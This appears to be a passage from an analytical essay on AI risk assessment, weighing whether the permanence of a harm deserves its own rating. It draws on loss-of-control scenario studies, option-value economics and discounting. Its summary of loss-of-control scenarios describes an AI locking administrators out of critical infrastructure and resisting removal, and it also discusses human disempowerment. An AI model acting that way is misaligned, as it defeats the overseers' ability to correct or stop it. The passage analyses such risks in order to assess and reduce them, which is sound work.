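Bostrom's 2013 version, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, replaces "terminal" with "crushing". An endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin people's quality of life, while a crushing harm kills them or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. This version also has a lower level, "imperceptible", and two wider scopes, trans-generational (affecting many generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

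The grid therefore has no separate place for permanence, which is split between scope and the definition of "crushing". Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, criticized a 2008 version of the grid for this. In that version, "transgenerational" already meant global and permanent, so the definition of an existential risk included permanence twice. Torres also objected to putting space and time on one axis, because the grid then had no cell for a harmful mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants. Torres proposed a third axis for time. The 2013 version is open to the same objections.

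On the 2013 grid, the comfortable loss of control is pan-generational but arguably only endurable, because people's lives remain pleasant. It therefore falls outside the existential corner, even though Grey and Segerie count permanent disempowerment as an existential risk. A time axis would at least show that the loss is permanent, but the assessor would still have to decide how bad it is to live well without being able to change the government.

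### Twelve scenarios of lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, has a separate axis for persistence. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

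They define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence as how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence therefore differs from irreversibility. If an AI system erased the only copy of a national archive in a minute and then stopped, the event would have low persistence, even though nobody could restore the archive.

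Stix and colleagues used economic loss as a proxy for both properties. They converted it to a logarithmic scale on which $1 is 0 and $550 trillion is 100, then divided the scale into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Less than about $1.4 billion of damage, and easy to contain | None |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | 8: two infrastructure failures, two pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation |
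| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent | 4, all of them human extinction |

The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 US national risk assessment and is adjusted for inflation. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, or 71 to 100 on the scale. Most of the concrete scenarios describe disasters that people eventually contain. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people take the systems offline and slowly recover.

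The researchers used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal and the graph can't show whether the two go together. Few of the 12 scenarios had enough detail for a separate estimate of persistence, and the researchers argue that the two are nearly equivalent in this set, citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. This is reasonable for a blackout, but the method can't plot harms that are severe and brief, or mild and permanent, which are the harms for which a separate axis is most useful.

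Money is a poor measure of the worst cases too. Valuing extinction at $550 trillion implies about $69,000 per person, whereas most of the Harm Severity Levels imply $10 million per death. If people lost control but still lived comfortably, the economic loss might be zero, or output might even rise, so the outcome would score close to zero for persistence even though it would never end. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their review because it is so uncertain. They acknowledge that economic loss may be an imperfect proxy and suggest measuring severity by health or wellbeing instead. The number of years until people could regain control would measure persistence more directly, with "never" as a possible value.

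Other classifications leave reversibility out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Most of these concern how a harm comes about rather than what remains afterwards. The paper cites two schemes that include reversibility. One is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that help determine which systemic risks to select.

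### Learning before an irreversible step

One argument for rating irreversibility separately comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. If people may later learn that the land was worth more undeveloped, developing it now removes the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar analysis, also in 1974.

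The same reasoning applies to a developer considering whether to publish a model's weights. In an invented example, publishing now brings a benefit of $10 million in the first year. By the start of the second year, tests will have shown whether the model is safe. There is a 90 percent chance that it is safe, in which case public weights are worth $100 million in the second year, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case they cause $600 million of damage that year.

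| Choice | Calculation, in $ millions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | $0 |
| Publish now | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 | $40 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 0.9 × 100 | $90 million |

A developer that considers only the first two choices will publish now. Waiting is worth $50 million more than publishing now, because the developer learns about the danger while it can still avoid it. The formula in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the option value as the second year's value if the developer decides after learning, minus its value if the developer decides beforehand. That is 90 − 30, or $60 million. Irreversibility therefore doesn't rule out publishing now, but the first year's benefit would have to be greater than $60 million to justify it.

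Suppose the developer can instead offer the model online, with the same benefits and dangers, and can withdraw it before the second year. It should release the model online at once, because it gets the first year's $10 million and still avoids the damage, for an expected value of $100 million. If left available, the model has a 10 percent chance of doing $600 million of damage whether it is offered online or its weights are published, yet the developer should wait only before publishing the weights. An assessor could treat the power to withdraw the model as a safeguard and lower the likelihood for the online version, but the developer couldn't tell from the lower rating that it should wait before publishing the weights.

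The argument assumes that the developer can learn without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree in *Quasi-Option Value* that the case for some development is stronger if only development produces the information. For instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth developing. Some dangers of an AI model may likewise appear only when a great many people use it, but the developer could learn about those from a limited online release, which it can end.

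Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Economists have disputed how widely the result applies when people can choose how much to invest, not just whether to. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it still holds widely, with exceptions that are probably unimportant in practice. Publishing a given set of model weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result is enough for that case.

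### A small chance every year

The other argument is that a small annual risk accumulates. If an unrecoverable loss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 percent. SP 800-30's Table G-3 rates the likelihood of an accident with a 1 percent annual chance as Very Low. An organization that repeated the assessment every year could record that rating 50 times without showing the risk over the whole period.

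A flood and an irreversible loss that each have a 1 percent yearly chance are equally likely to happen within 50 years. After a flood, a city can rebuild and raise its levees. If the city loses something it can't recover, it has no chance to protect it better next time, so it has to learn from tests, near misses and smaller failures beforehand.

The 39.5 percent figure assumes the yearly chance stays at 1 percent. At that rate, the loss eventually becomes almost certain. If people halved the yearly chance every ten years, the total chance would never exceed about 18 percent.

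Irreversible actions make this worse because they can prolong the danger. Suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance each year of enabling a disaster. If the developer offers it only online and withdraws it after two years, the total chance is about 2 percent. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, and the total chance rises toward 39.5 percent over 50 years unless defenses improve or people stop using the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that safeguards on published models are relatively easy to remove and that nobody can rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

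This argument doesn't require a second rating of harm, because an assessor can state the likelihood over a longer period, as with accrued risk on the Berkeley scale.

### Counting the same loss twice

People who oppose a separate rating can argue that a permanent loss is just a large one. A full count adds up the losses in every future year, so a loss that never ends is already bigger than one that lasts ten years. Raising the rating again because the loss is permanent would count the same years twice.

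Economists who work on quasi-option value largely agree. Fisher and Hanemann write that it isn't a separate component of benefit if the analyst properly accounts for the chance to learn. The OECD likewise treats it as a reminder to decide rationally, not as part of what a forest is worth. In the example of the model weights, the $60 million isn't extra damage, and a developer that includes waiting among its choices will reach the right decision without calculating it.

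The same reasoning applies to extinction. Torres recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the difference between losing 99 percent of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 percent. Killing the last 1 percent would add only about 80 million deaths to a toll of 7.9 billion, but Parfit gives that step so much weight because the survivors could have built a new civilization. An assessor who counts the survivors' descendants has already included that loss in the total and needs no second rating for permanence.

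The difficulty is that a full count depends on how far ahead the assessor looks and on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future losses lose weight compared with present ones. Suppose an AI failure destroys a service worth $1 billion a year, either for ten years or forever:

| Which years count | Ten-year loss | Permanent loss | Permanent loss compared with ten-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
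| The first year only | $1 billion | $1 billion | The same |
| 50 years, no discounting | $10 billion | $50 billion | 5 times |
| All years, discounted at 7% | $7.0 billion | $14.3 billion | 2 times |
| All years, discounted at 3% | $8.5 billion | $33.3 billion | 3.9 times |
| All years, discounted at 1% | $9.5 billion | $100 billion | 10.6 times |

SP 800-30's tables don't specify the period over which to count a loss or the discount rate to apply. Two assessors could both say they had included permanence, even if one treated a permanent loss as twice as bad as a temporary one and the other treated it as ten times as bad. Some assessors may also lower the discount rate because a loss is irreversible and then add an option value. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that these two adjustments are equivalent under certain conditions, so making both could count permanence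 twice.

Double counting is a strong objection to a permanence score that an assessor adds to the impact rating or multiplies by it. The objection is much weaker for a written entry that stays out of the calculation, such as "service restored within three weeks" or "control cannot be regained". Such an entry adds information that the H-3 rating can leave out, since H-3 can rate both a temporary outage and a permanent loss of control High. An organization that estimates its losses in numbers, over a stated period and at a stated discount rate, has less need of the entry, but would still need it for a loss that nobody knows how to quantify, such as the loss of a country's ability to govern itself.
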